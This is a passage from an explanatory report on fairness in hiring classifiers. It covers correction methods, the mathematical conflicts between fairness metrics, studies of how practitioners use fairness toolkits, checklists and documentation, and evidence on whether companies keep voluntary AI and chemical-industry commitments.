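These figures become the weights for a new round of training, which can use any standard method that accepts weights. The procedure measures the gap in the new classifier, adjusts the penalties and trains again. The result is a mixture of classifiers from different rounds, and the system picks one at random for each applicant. Two people with identical CVs may get different answers, which an employer would struggle to explain. A variant called grid search avoids this by trying a range of penalties and keeping a single classifier.

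Developers also need to read the settings carefully. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on correction methods, notes that the grid search in AI Fairness 360 can allow a difference between two groups of twice the limit the developer enters. The method compares each group with the overall average, so one group can be above the average by the full limit and the other below it by the same amount. The limit applies only to the training data, so the gap may be larger among new applicants.

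Full demographic parity would reduce the number of suited people the employer could interview if it had perfect information. It now interviews 540 people, and with perfect information all of them could be suited. Equal selection rates would require it to interview 360 people from group A and 180 from group B. Group B has only 150 suited people, so at most 510 of the 540 could be suited. A real classifier might lose less than this, because it is already far from perfect. Fairlearn points out that many models can be about equally accurate and yet treat groups very differently, in which case a developer can narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy by choosing a model that treats the groups more equally.

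### Setting a different threshold for each group

The simplest correction is to change the decision threshold. This requires no retraining, so an employer can do it with a purchased classifier, provided the product outputs scores.

Suppose that 27 people from group B scored between 0.52 and 0.6, and that 15 of them are suited. If the employer lowers the threshold for group B to 0.52 and keeps 0.6 for group A, it gets these results.

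| | Group A | Group B at 0.6 | Group B at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who advance | 400 | 140 | 167 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 28% | 33.4% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 10% | 13.4% |
| Precision | 80% | 75% | 71.9% |

The classifier now meets equal opportunity, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.84, above the four-fifths line. It also comes very close to equalised odds, but only because of the numbers in this example. More often, a threshold that equalises one error rate leaves the other unequal. Hardt and colleagues solve this by using two thresholds within a group and deciding at random for people who score between them. Their method can reach equalised odds only by limiting accuracy for every group to what the classifier achieves for the group it predicts worst.

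The employer must hold 27 extra interviews, 12 of them with unsuited people, and the gap in precision grows from 5 points to 8. If it can hold only 540 interviews, it must also raise the threshold for group A and reject people who would otherwise have advanced. It also needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. An applicant from group A with a score of 0.58 is rejected, while one from group B with 0.55 advances.

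In the United States, using separate thresholds by race or sex may be illegal. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to forbid employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A classifier that scores CVs may not count as a "test", but an employer that openly used separate thresholds would also risk an ordinary claim of intentional discrimination.

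Corrections made during development are probably safer legally if they produce one formula and one threshold for everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while designing it, but restricted when they can throw out the results afterwards because of race. It is unclear how this applies to a model that a developer retrains every few months. Reweighing with group as an input would be hard to defend, since in the example it has the same effect as setting thresholds of about 0.63 for group A and 0.53 for group B.

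### Why the measures conflict

Lowering the threshold for group B improved equal opportunity but worsened predictive parity. Better engineering can reduce this trade-off but usually cannot remove it, because the measures are mathematically linked.

Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is suited. Let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) be precision. In a group of N people, the classifier advances TPR × p × N suited people and FPR × (1 − p) × N unsuited people. Precision fixes the ratio of unsuited to suited people among those who advance at (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore

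FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose a developer raises both the true positive rate and precision to 0.8 in both groups. In group A, where the base rate is 40%, the false positive rate must be 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 13.3%. In group B, where the base rate is 30%, it must be 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%. No algorithm can make these two rates equal while the other figures stay the same. The selection rates would be 40% and 30%, so the classifier would also fail demographic parity.

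Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had independently proved a similar result for scores in 2016. They showed that if a score means the same thing in each group, people with the same outcome generally cannot also have the same average score across groups, unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Either condition is enough, although Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) write in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* as though both had to hold.

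In the dispute over COMPAS, applying the formula in reverse to ProPublica's figures gives reoffending rates of about 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the score had caught 72% of reoffenders and had a precision of 63% in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 45% and 27%. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap followed from the difference in recorded reoffending rates and the weakness of the score.

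### When the conflict matters less

The result concerns exact equality, and small differences may be tolerable. If the base rate in group B were 38% instead of 30%, its false positive rate would be 12.3%, only one point below group A's. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap. With a true positive rate and precision of 95%, the original base rates would give false positive rates of 3.3% and 2.1%. Hardt and colleagues make a related point in favour of equalised odds, which becomes easier to achieve as a classifier improves.

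It also matters who each error harms. In hiring, false positives do applicants little harm, so an employer could reasonably aim for equal true positive rates and precision and accept unequal false positive rates. That choice would be much harder to defend in bail decisions.

Recorded base rates can be wrong. An introduction to group fairness from O'Reilly describes one view that observations such as test scores reflect each group's abilities, and an opposing view that all groups have the same abilities, so a difference in scores reflects something else. Someone who holds the second view will think that the true base rates in the hiring example are equal and that the conflict comes from the records. This may be right, but it doesn't correct the records, and the developer still needs data to train and test the classifier.

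### What no toolkit can settle

Biased labels distort most of a toolkit's measurements, and Fairlearn warns that a company's job evaluations may be biased. Suppose that in the hiring example managers wrongly recorded 50 suited people from group B as unsuited, and that the classifier advanced ten of them. A toolkit would calculate a true positive rate of 70% for group B, but the real rate would be 115 out of 200, or 57.5%. Equalising the recorded rates would leave much of the real gap between the groups in place.

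Even with accurate labels, the same statistics can have different causes. Hardt and colleagues show this with two constructed cases. In one, the best score for predicting who will repay a loan uses people's group, or a stand-in such as the language they speak at home. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, and the best score uses wealth alone. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second. But the outcomes, groups and scores have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no test that uses only those three variables can tell the cases apart, and most metrics in a fairness toolkit are tests of this kind.

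The user also decides which groups to compare. A classifier might treat women and men equally overall, and older and younger people too, but reject far too many older women. The What-If Tool can split data by two characteristics at once, and AIF360's *Getting Started* describes a function that searches for badly treated subgroups. Neither can find a group that the data doesn't record. Small groups are also difficult to measure, because if only ten suited applicants are older women from group B, a single decision changes their true positive rate by 10 percentage points.

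In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and four colleagues described the wider problem as five "abstraction traps", mistakes that designers make when they consider a model apart from the people and institutions around it. The framing trap is to test only part of the system that has to be fair. For example, a classifier could advance equal shares of both groups to interviewers who then reject most of group B. The portability trap is to reuse a model where it doesn't fit, such as by selling a hospital a screener trained on one company's sales staff. A developer falls into the formalism trap by treating a ratio as the whole meaning of fairness, which may also include giving applicants an explanation or a chance to appeal.

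The other two traps concern the effects of introducing a system and whether to introduce one at all. Recruiters may stop reading CVs carefully once they have a score, and applicants may rewrite theirs to suit the software. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to anticipate such changes the ripple effect trap. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technical. If nobody at the company can say what makes a good employee, a structured interview may be better than any classifier.

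The makers of the toolkits accept much of this. Weerts and colleagues write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, and that using Fairlearn properly may sometimes mean arguing against deployment. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that IBM restricts AI Fairness 360 to allocation and risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. But by the time a developer has the table that a toolkit needs, someone has usually chosen the target, collected the labels and decided to build the system. Nguyen and colleagues criticise the main toolkits for concentrating on model development and neglecting the earlier stage when a team decides what the system must do.

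### Models that generate text

All the formulas above need a prediction, a true outcome and a group for each person. If an employer asks a language model to answer "interview" or "reject" for every CV, the model is acting as a classifier, and a toolkit can calculate the usual rates. If the model instead writes a summary of each CV for a recruiter, there is no false positive to count. A summary can be accurate and still leave out an applicant's best qualification. To compare summaries between groups, someone first has to decide what makes one summary worse than another.

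The corrections are also hard to apply to language models. An employer that uses a vendor's language model usually can't reweight its training data or add a constraint to its training. Changing the threshold requires a score, and a language model asked to score the same applicant twice may give different numbers.

AI Fairness 360 works best on data in tables, according to its documentation. Fairlearn's metrics work for any classifier, but its maintainers have not yet looked at using it on text or images. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool helps developers find the kinds of text on which a model performs poorly, and Mim found fairness projects designed for language models. These tools can help a developer find bad outputs, but an employer would still need to know how a summary affected the recruiter's decision.

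## What happens when practitioners use toolkits and checklists at work?

Fairlearn can calculate a true positive rate in seconds, but somebody has to decide to run it, understand the result and persuade a manager to act on it. Researchers have learned about this work mostly by asking the people who do it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. The review covers all of these, so its totals do not describe fairness work alone.

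### A review of 161 studies

The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that gathered evidence from people working in industry, and left out papers that only built or tested a tool. They read all 161 papers without generative AI and sorted the findings into themes.

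Researchers have found progress in how practitioners address fairness. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work until a researcher raised it. Where teams did test for it, they usually did so because of a public scandal or one determined employee. Studies published since 2023 more often describe set procedures, specialised jobs such as responsible AI engineer, and regular use of toolkits that participants in earlier studies had never heard of. Good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets.

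However, more than 120 of the papers report that companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. More than 100 report that the available policies, processes and tools are too general for the job. One of them, a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe by Jacques Bughin, found that companies struggle to apply the guidelines published by large technology firms, mainly because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of development. Papers from 2025 still report both problems, so the new roles and tools have not eliminated them.

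The totals show how often researchers heard a complaint, but not how many companies it applies to, because a workshop with a dozen people counts as much as Bughin's survey. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Only three papers reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers study people in the setting where they work, and only two reported controlled experiments. People who agree to talk to researchers about fairness are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and they may describe their employer's procedures as they are meant to work rather than as they do.

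Most participants worked in the United States or Europe, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The American share is unclear, since the reviewers put it at about 80% of papers in one part of their review and 38% in another. Most of the studies concern predictive models, so they provide more evidence about classifiers than about systems that generate text.

The evidence of a rise since 2023 mostly comes from comparing different people at different times. A 2024 survey, for example, found more concern about fairness than another research team had found in 2019, but the two teams recruited participants differently. An interview study by Vaast avoids this problem because the same 26 practitioners took part in 2020 and 2023. They thought their field had begun to treat AI ethics as more important, but their perception doesn't show that products changed.

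Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review. They know the field well, but they were partly judging their own work, so some of the individual studies are worth looking at.

### Using a toolkit for the first time

An earlier study, led in 2022 by the review's lead author, Wesley Deng, came closer to observing people at work. It recruited 11 practitioners who had encountered fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each built a model to help teachers decide which students needed extra tutoring, using about 650 records of Portuguese secondary school students that included their grades and family details. In an hour-long interview, each participant then explored two toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one and tried to use it while thinking aloud.

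Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of the seven considered whether other data might act as a proxy for those attributes. In the hiring example, a classifier that isn't given an applicant's group can still use their postcode, and its impact ratio could easily remain at 0.70. If the employer deleted the group column from its records, it could no longer calculate the ratio.

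Some participants also changed the problem to suit the software. Seven had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because both toolkits supported classification better and it had more example code. A yes-or-no prediction may well suit a decision about who gets a tutor, but that wasn't why these participants chose it. Only two people in the study objected to letting a toolkit determine the problem.

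Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' tutorials. This is common and usually harmless with an unfamiliar library, but a fairness tutorial includes a metric and a sensitive attribute that someone else chose for a different dataset. Only one participant tried to work out what those choices would mean for the students.

The participants were beginners with limited time, and they may have wanted to finish and collect their $50 gift card. Experienced users might do better. But several participants said they would look for the same shortcuts at work. In a separate survey by the research team, 14 of the 24 practitioners who answered the question also said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 did not know. These figures are rough, because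 the survey had only 56 respondents and many skipped questions or dropped out.

### Running every metric

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) offers a better test of whether toolkits change behaviour. The study recruited 30 practitioners, of whom 20 had used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 and 10 had no practical experience of algorithmic fairness. All of them investigated whether a hospital could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The 10 beginners then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, on predicting which people would make heavy use of medical services.

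The beginners gave little thought to fairness in the first task. In the second, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, compared metrics and considered corrections. The tutorial may not fully explain the change, because no group of beginners did both tasks without it, and the interviewer had meanwhile been asking the participants about harm. One participant said that the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had.

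Twelve of the 30 participants ran every metric in the toolkits without considering what it meant or whether it suited the task, and accepted the model if certain metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. Six of the ten beginners did this, but only two of the 11 most experienced participants. The 2026 review, which Balayn co-wrote, describes the same result more harshly, as an attempt to justify the model with whichever metrics the practitioners had picked. The original study is better evidence of carelessness than of bad faith.

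A team can produce a misleading report through carelessness alone, because fairness metrics can conflict. A team that runs dozens of them will usually find some that look good and some that look bad. In the hiring example, lowering the threshold for group B satisfied equal opportunity and the four-fifths rule but widened the gap in precision. A team that hadn't decided beforehand which measure mattered could report the two successes and omit the precision gap without feeling that it had hidden anything. Choosing the main metric before seeing the results takes little effort and would make this harder to do.

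How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter, as did how long they had worked on it. All ten participants who had learned through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by how well they fitted the case, but only half of those who had learned mainly from the code did. Four participants mentioned machine learning ethics courses that had introduced a toolkit, but none of the four brought up any harms in the interview. The groups are small, and people who seek out researchers may already be more critical, but the pattern should concern any company that plans to train its staff by handing them a toolkit.

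Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits changed how much people thought about harms the metrics leave out, such as building a system that nobody should use. Selbst and colleagues had warned that designers could mistake a metric for the whole of fairness. Among participants with more experience of fairness, 55% expressed similar concerns about toolkits.

### What a checklist can add

A checklist can cover things that no metric measures, including whether to build the system at all. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, developed one through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Their checklist covers six stages, from first imagining a system to monitoring it after launch. At the first stage, a team considers who might be harmed and how,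 and weighs that against the expected benefits. Later, the team defines its own fairness criteria and tests the system against them.

The checklist sets no thresholds. Before they saw it, some participants had worried that a fairness checklist might include thresholds and that teams would then aim for the number. One manager said such an item would be "easy to game, without making things more fair." Others remembered security checklists that had given people false confidence. The worry is sensible, but without thresholds, a team whose classifier has an impact ratio of 0.70 can complete every item honestly, decide that 0.70 meets its own criteria, and launch.

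Experience in other industries shows that even a good checklist can fail if people don't use it properly. Checklists were already widespread in commercial aviation in the 1980s, when their misuse contributed to a series of crashes. Pilots had skipped or combined items that seemed to duplicate other checks. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better model for AI, since its checklists exist mainly to ensure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, including risks that nobody could have listed in advance.

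Many participants wanted a checklist because their companies had no regular point for raising concerns. One data scientist said that engineers occasionally happened to notice something that looked unfair and discussed it among themselves. Another participant said that when a team has too much to do, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes." An official step could also protect the person who speaks up, since an engineer who reports a gap because a checklist requires it is less exposed than one who interrupts a launch meeting uninvited. Participants were describing what they hoped a checklist would do, not results they had seen.

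The practitioners also expected trouble with two parts of the checklist. Most thought they lacked the resources to consult the different groups that a system would affect. Teams typically tracked a product's speed, revenue and number of users after launch, but not its fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand.

Somebody must also adapt a general checklist to a particular product. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 13 practitioners from seven organisations worked through how they would adapt the 2020 checklist. They mostly expected the job to fall to project or product managers, who would need data scientists to tell them which items applied. Some items were hard to turn into tasks. One participant loved the question about who would gain or lose power because of a system, but predicted that colleagues would ask what they were supposed to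 do about it. Another said that the checklist did not improve because nobody clearly owned it.

One participant described a checklist that seemed to work. Their team, which did data science consulting in health care, discussed an ethics checklist at the start of each project, sometimes as part of a half-day meeting. If a colleague later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point back to that discussion, in which they had decided they needed the information to measure disparities. Most participants in the 2022 toolkit study had missed that measuring disparities requires this information.

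In their review, Deng and colleagues cite the 2024 checklist study as a sign that practitioners now build fairness checklists into their work. The study is weak support for that claim because only four of its 13 participants had used a fairness or ethics checklist before. Three of those four had used the one designed by Madaio and colleagues. The other nine participants adapted that checklist because the researchers asked them to.

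### Datasheets and model cards

Many companies also ask teams to document their datasets and models. A datasheet describes a dataset's contents, collection method and suitable uses, and a model card states a model's purpose, test results and limits.

In a 2021 study of datasheets, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a problem to solve with a dataset she had chosen for its ethical faults, and asked them to think aloud. The 11 who also received a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. Deng and colleagues cited Boyd's work in 2022 when they proposed that fairness toolkits should teach people to write and read such documents. The evidence is encouraging, but the group was small and the study measured what engineers noticed. An engineer who notices that a hiring dataset underrates one group must still find better data or convince someone to stop.

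In *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. An employer choosing a model to screen job applicants would care most about the last two. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. The prospect of more downloads gives developers a reason to write good cards, but it doesn't make their models fairer.

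The 2026 review found that documentation inside companies had become more common and more standardised since 2022. Practitioners still complained that nobody was clearly responsible for it, that teams followed different standards, and that models changed faster than anyone could update the documents. Some worried that it was becoming paperwork for its own sake.

A model card that accurately reports an impact ratio of 0.70 is useful to a careful buyer, but it doesn't help the applicants in group B until the developer changes the model, or an employer changes the threshold or refuses to buy. The same is true of a completed checklist or a page of metrics. Researchers have mostly studied whether practitioners produce these documents and what practitioners think of them, which is much easier than finding out whether the final classifier treats anyone differently.

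### Deadlines, staff and the power to stop a launch

In many companies, the person who finds a problem cannot fix it. Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues often said they could point out a harm, but that the people who had requested the model would decide whether to deploy it. Two said the decision to build a system depended mainly on how much time and money it would save the business. Very few could name a person or group with clear responsibility, such as an ethics committee. Some thought developers should take responsibility because they knew the system best, while others thought senior managers should.

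Deadlines make the tools less effective, even when everyone means well. A software engineer told Madaio and colleagues, "I get paid to go fast," explaining that competitors released updates every week. Another participant, whose company had no set time for raising concerns, felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for doing so. Several feared for their careers. One recalled a panel where senior staff told a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about the consequences.

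The 2026 review suggests these conditions are ordinary. Responsible AI teams are often short of staff, and managers tend to assign engineers to the product first. Fairness evaluations have to fit the product team's schedule, so practitioners test less thoroughly than they would like. The specialist jobs created since 2023 help, but the people in them still report having far fewer staff than the teams that build the models, and many burn out.

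Such jobs can also be insecure. The reviewers cite interview research by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) and Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023). Ali and colleagues describe how people who promote ethics inside technology companies, whom they call "ethics entrepreneurs", bear the risks of doing so as individuals. A company can therefore make someone responsible for fairness but give them little protection if they delay a profitable product.

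Small companies find it even harder. Practitioners at start-ups told researchers they saw the value of testing for bias but were trying to keep the business alive. This matters for hiring because an employer may buy its classifier from a start-up with no specialist staff.

Existing law does not reliably solve the staffing problem. A few studies in the review looked at finance, human resources and health care, where discrimination and privacy laws already apply. Organisations in these fields often showed commitment by making fairness testing a formal requirement, but they rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it, and the testing remained improvised.

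One proposed remedy is an algorithm review board, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects. A board that could delay a launch would address the weakness that Balayn's participants described. The reviewers report that such boards remain rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the normal development process, without which they can find problems but not fix them.

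### When several companies share the work

A fairness test may also need information that no single company has. Suppose a vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's language model and sells it to an employer. The vendor wants to check selection rates by sex and race, but the employer holds the applicants' records and may not want to share them. The model's developer probably knows nothing about these applicants, and the vendor and employer know little about how the developer trained the model.

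Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see other firms' decisions. Deng and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more products depend on general-purpose models, although few of the studies they reviewed examined it. Under Title VII, the employer is responsible for the results of its hiring process, but in this arrangement it may be the company that understands the classifier least.

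Dividing the work can also change what engineers see as their job. In a 2023 study of AI supply chains, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they lacked the power or ability to answer them. This is understandable when an engineer builds one component and never learns who will use it. But when each company fills in a checklist about possible harm, they can all give reasonable answers that leave the matter to someone else.

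### What persuades a company to pay

Practitioners do sometimes get time and money for fairness work. It helps when the work takes less effort, and many praise toolkits for sparing them from writing every test from scratch. One recent study in the 2026 review found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, particularly where their employer supported them in learning the tools. In two other studies, teams put more effort into explaining their models once it was clear that customers wanted this. In the 2022 survey, 22 of the 24 people who answered a question about this kind of demand said that stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness.

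Some practitioners also add fairness work to existing company requirements. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023), based on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, describes them using requirements such as privacy assessments when fairness work lacked resources. A participant in the 2024 checklist study did the same to spare colleagues from "review fatigue."

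The tactic gets fairness onto the agenda quickly, but Madaio and colleagues warn that a company may come to treat fairness as a branch of privacy. Fairness and privacy can require opposite decisions. A privacy reviewer may want the team to collect as little personal information as possible, but the team cannot calculate an impact ratio without knowing which demographic group each applicant belongs to.

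Regulation appears to be among the strongest arguments. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners told their managers that the company would need this work to operate in a regulated market. A product manager can weigh an engineer's opinion that a classifier is unfair against a deadline, but a warning that it may be illegal gives the legal department a reason to get involved. The argument therefore works best in companies with established legal and compliance staff, which many start-ups lack.

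Differences between topics and countries fit this account. In all four studies that compared how practitioners ranked responsible AI concerns, privacy came first. The reviewers attribute this to privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Fairness ranked high in two of the studies and lower in the other two. Practitioners in Europe were also more consistently aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and often said they had learned about it through EU rules. Neither pattern proves that law was the cause. German participants, for instance, also credited their country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in how a company is run.

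Companies may act before a law takes effect. The reviewers found that the prospect of rules such as the EU's AI Act had led some to write internal policies, create specialist roles and set aside money. Most of this evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts of what persuaded their managers, so it's hard to tell how much the companies would have done anyway. The effect may fade if a government delays the rules or stops enforcing them. An American engineer who once cited the four-fifths rule to get time for testing has a weaker case now that the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact, although private lawsuits and state laws still pose a legal risk.

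Legal pressure can also lead companies to adopt procedures that change little in practice. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by creating personnel policies and procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where the treatment of employees had changed little. Deng and colleagues see early signs of the same "symbolic compliance" in responsible AI, where a company can set up a committee and complete its documents without changing a product.

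They recommend that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. In the hiring example, if a rule required only a fairness assessment, an employer could comply by filing a report with the figure 0.70. If the rule also required the employer to explain what it did next, the engineer who found the gap would be much more likely to get time to reduce it.

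## Do companies keep the promises they make in voluntary codes?

An engineer who wants time to fix a biased classifier has a better argument if the company has publicly promised to test for bias. Many companies have made promises about their technology, whether on their own, through a trade association, or at a government's request. The most detailed evidence on whether companies keep such promises concerns developers of large AI models and the chemical industry.

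### The case for voluntary codes

Supporters value voluntary codes partly for their speed. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The White House announced commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 without a new law. In a study of pollution programmes, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write that self-regulation gives officials a tool "that does not require an act of Congress."

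Companies can also revise their codes easily, and faster than most legislatures could amend a law. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published version 3.0 of its policy on catastrophic risks in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May.

Voluntary codes let companies try out methods before a law requires one of them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to the one Anthropic first published in 2023, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on these frameworks. A code can also be adopted across countries more easily than a statute. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can pursue aims other than minimizing their legal risk.

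Self-interest may also encourage companies to keep their promises. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that one company's failure often harms its whole industry, which gives competitors a reason to care about each other's conduct. Even without formal penalties, they can embarrass the worst performers and teach each other better methods.

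### Why promises may fail

Suppose ten vendors of hiring software jointly promise to test their classifiers for bias and fix what they find. Each vendor pays for its own tests, but all ten share the improved reputation, including any vendor that never runs a test. Economists call this free riding. Vague terms make it easier, because a vendor can run one metric on one old dataset and say it has tested. If nobody monitors the promise, a vendor can say so without running any tests.

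The vendor with the worst classifier may be the most eager to join a voluntary code. If its product has an impact ratio of 0.70, membership makes the product look as good as a competitor's with a ratio of 0.95. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this a "smoke screen" that hides differences between companies from outsiders. The other vendors may be unable to punish a member that breaks the code, since antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

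### Scoring the White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The commitments applied only to new generative models more powerful than existing ones, so they did not cover an ordinary hiring classifier. They did include considering bias and discrimination.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company earned a mark only if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the full team settled the rest by discussion. That is modest agreement, since two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time. The team partly blames the commitments' ambiguous wording, which must also have made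 it hard for companies to know what they had promised.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied greatly between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
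| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack its own models to find faults (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. According to the paper's text, 11 of the 16 companies, including Palantir, scored zero for protecting them, which makes the average 17%. The paper's tables instead show full marks for Palantir, which would raise the average to 23%. It is the lowest average either way.

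The highest average is inflated because half the companies received full marks for labelling generated images and audio even though they did not make models that produce either. Without those 32 automatic marks, the companies would have earned 50% of the available marks overall.

The results on bias are not very reassuring. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House's list, which included bias and discrimination. Seven companies earned the mark for reporting on risks to society. The title of the commitment to research those risks includes "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but none of the four indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from the commitment covers either.

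### What the scores cannot show

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have protected its weights well without publishing the details. It might have withheld them for good reason, because a detailed description of security measures can help a thief. But for every security indicator, at least one company had published enough to earn the mark, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

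The marks could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a step in the right direction even if it also did something that undermined that step. Meta earned the mark for protecting children because of its work with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before 2023 or from similar companies that never signed.

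Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments tailored to a company's role, because it makes little sense to ask a company that mostly doesn't develop models to protect model weights. Finally, they want the public to be able to verify what companies did, for example through a report six months after signing that lists each company's actions on each commitment and what it changed as a result.

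A new White House accord follows only part of this advice. President Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up "robust internal controls," work with an independent external auditor and have a committee of its board evaluate the auditors' reports. An auditor can see evidence that a company would never publish, which would help with the weakness in the 2023 commitments. But a report to the board does not inform the public, and an auditor may be reluctant to criticise the company that pays it. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, though Trump called it "morally binding."

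### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In the chemical industry, researchers can compare companies that made a promise with those that did not. The industry's reputation fell sharply in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

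The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not say by how much. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

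King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that facilities must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. About 130 of the firms took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

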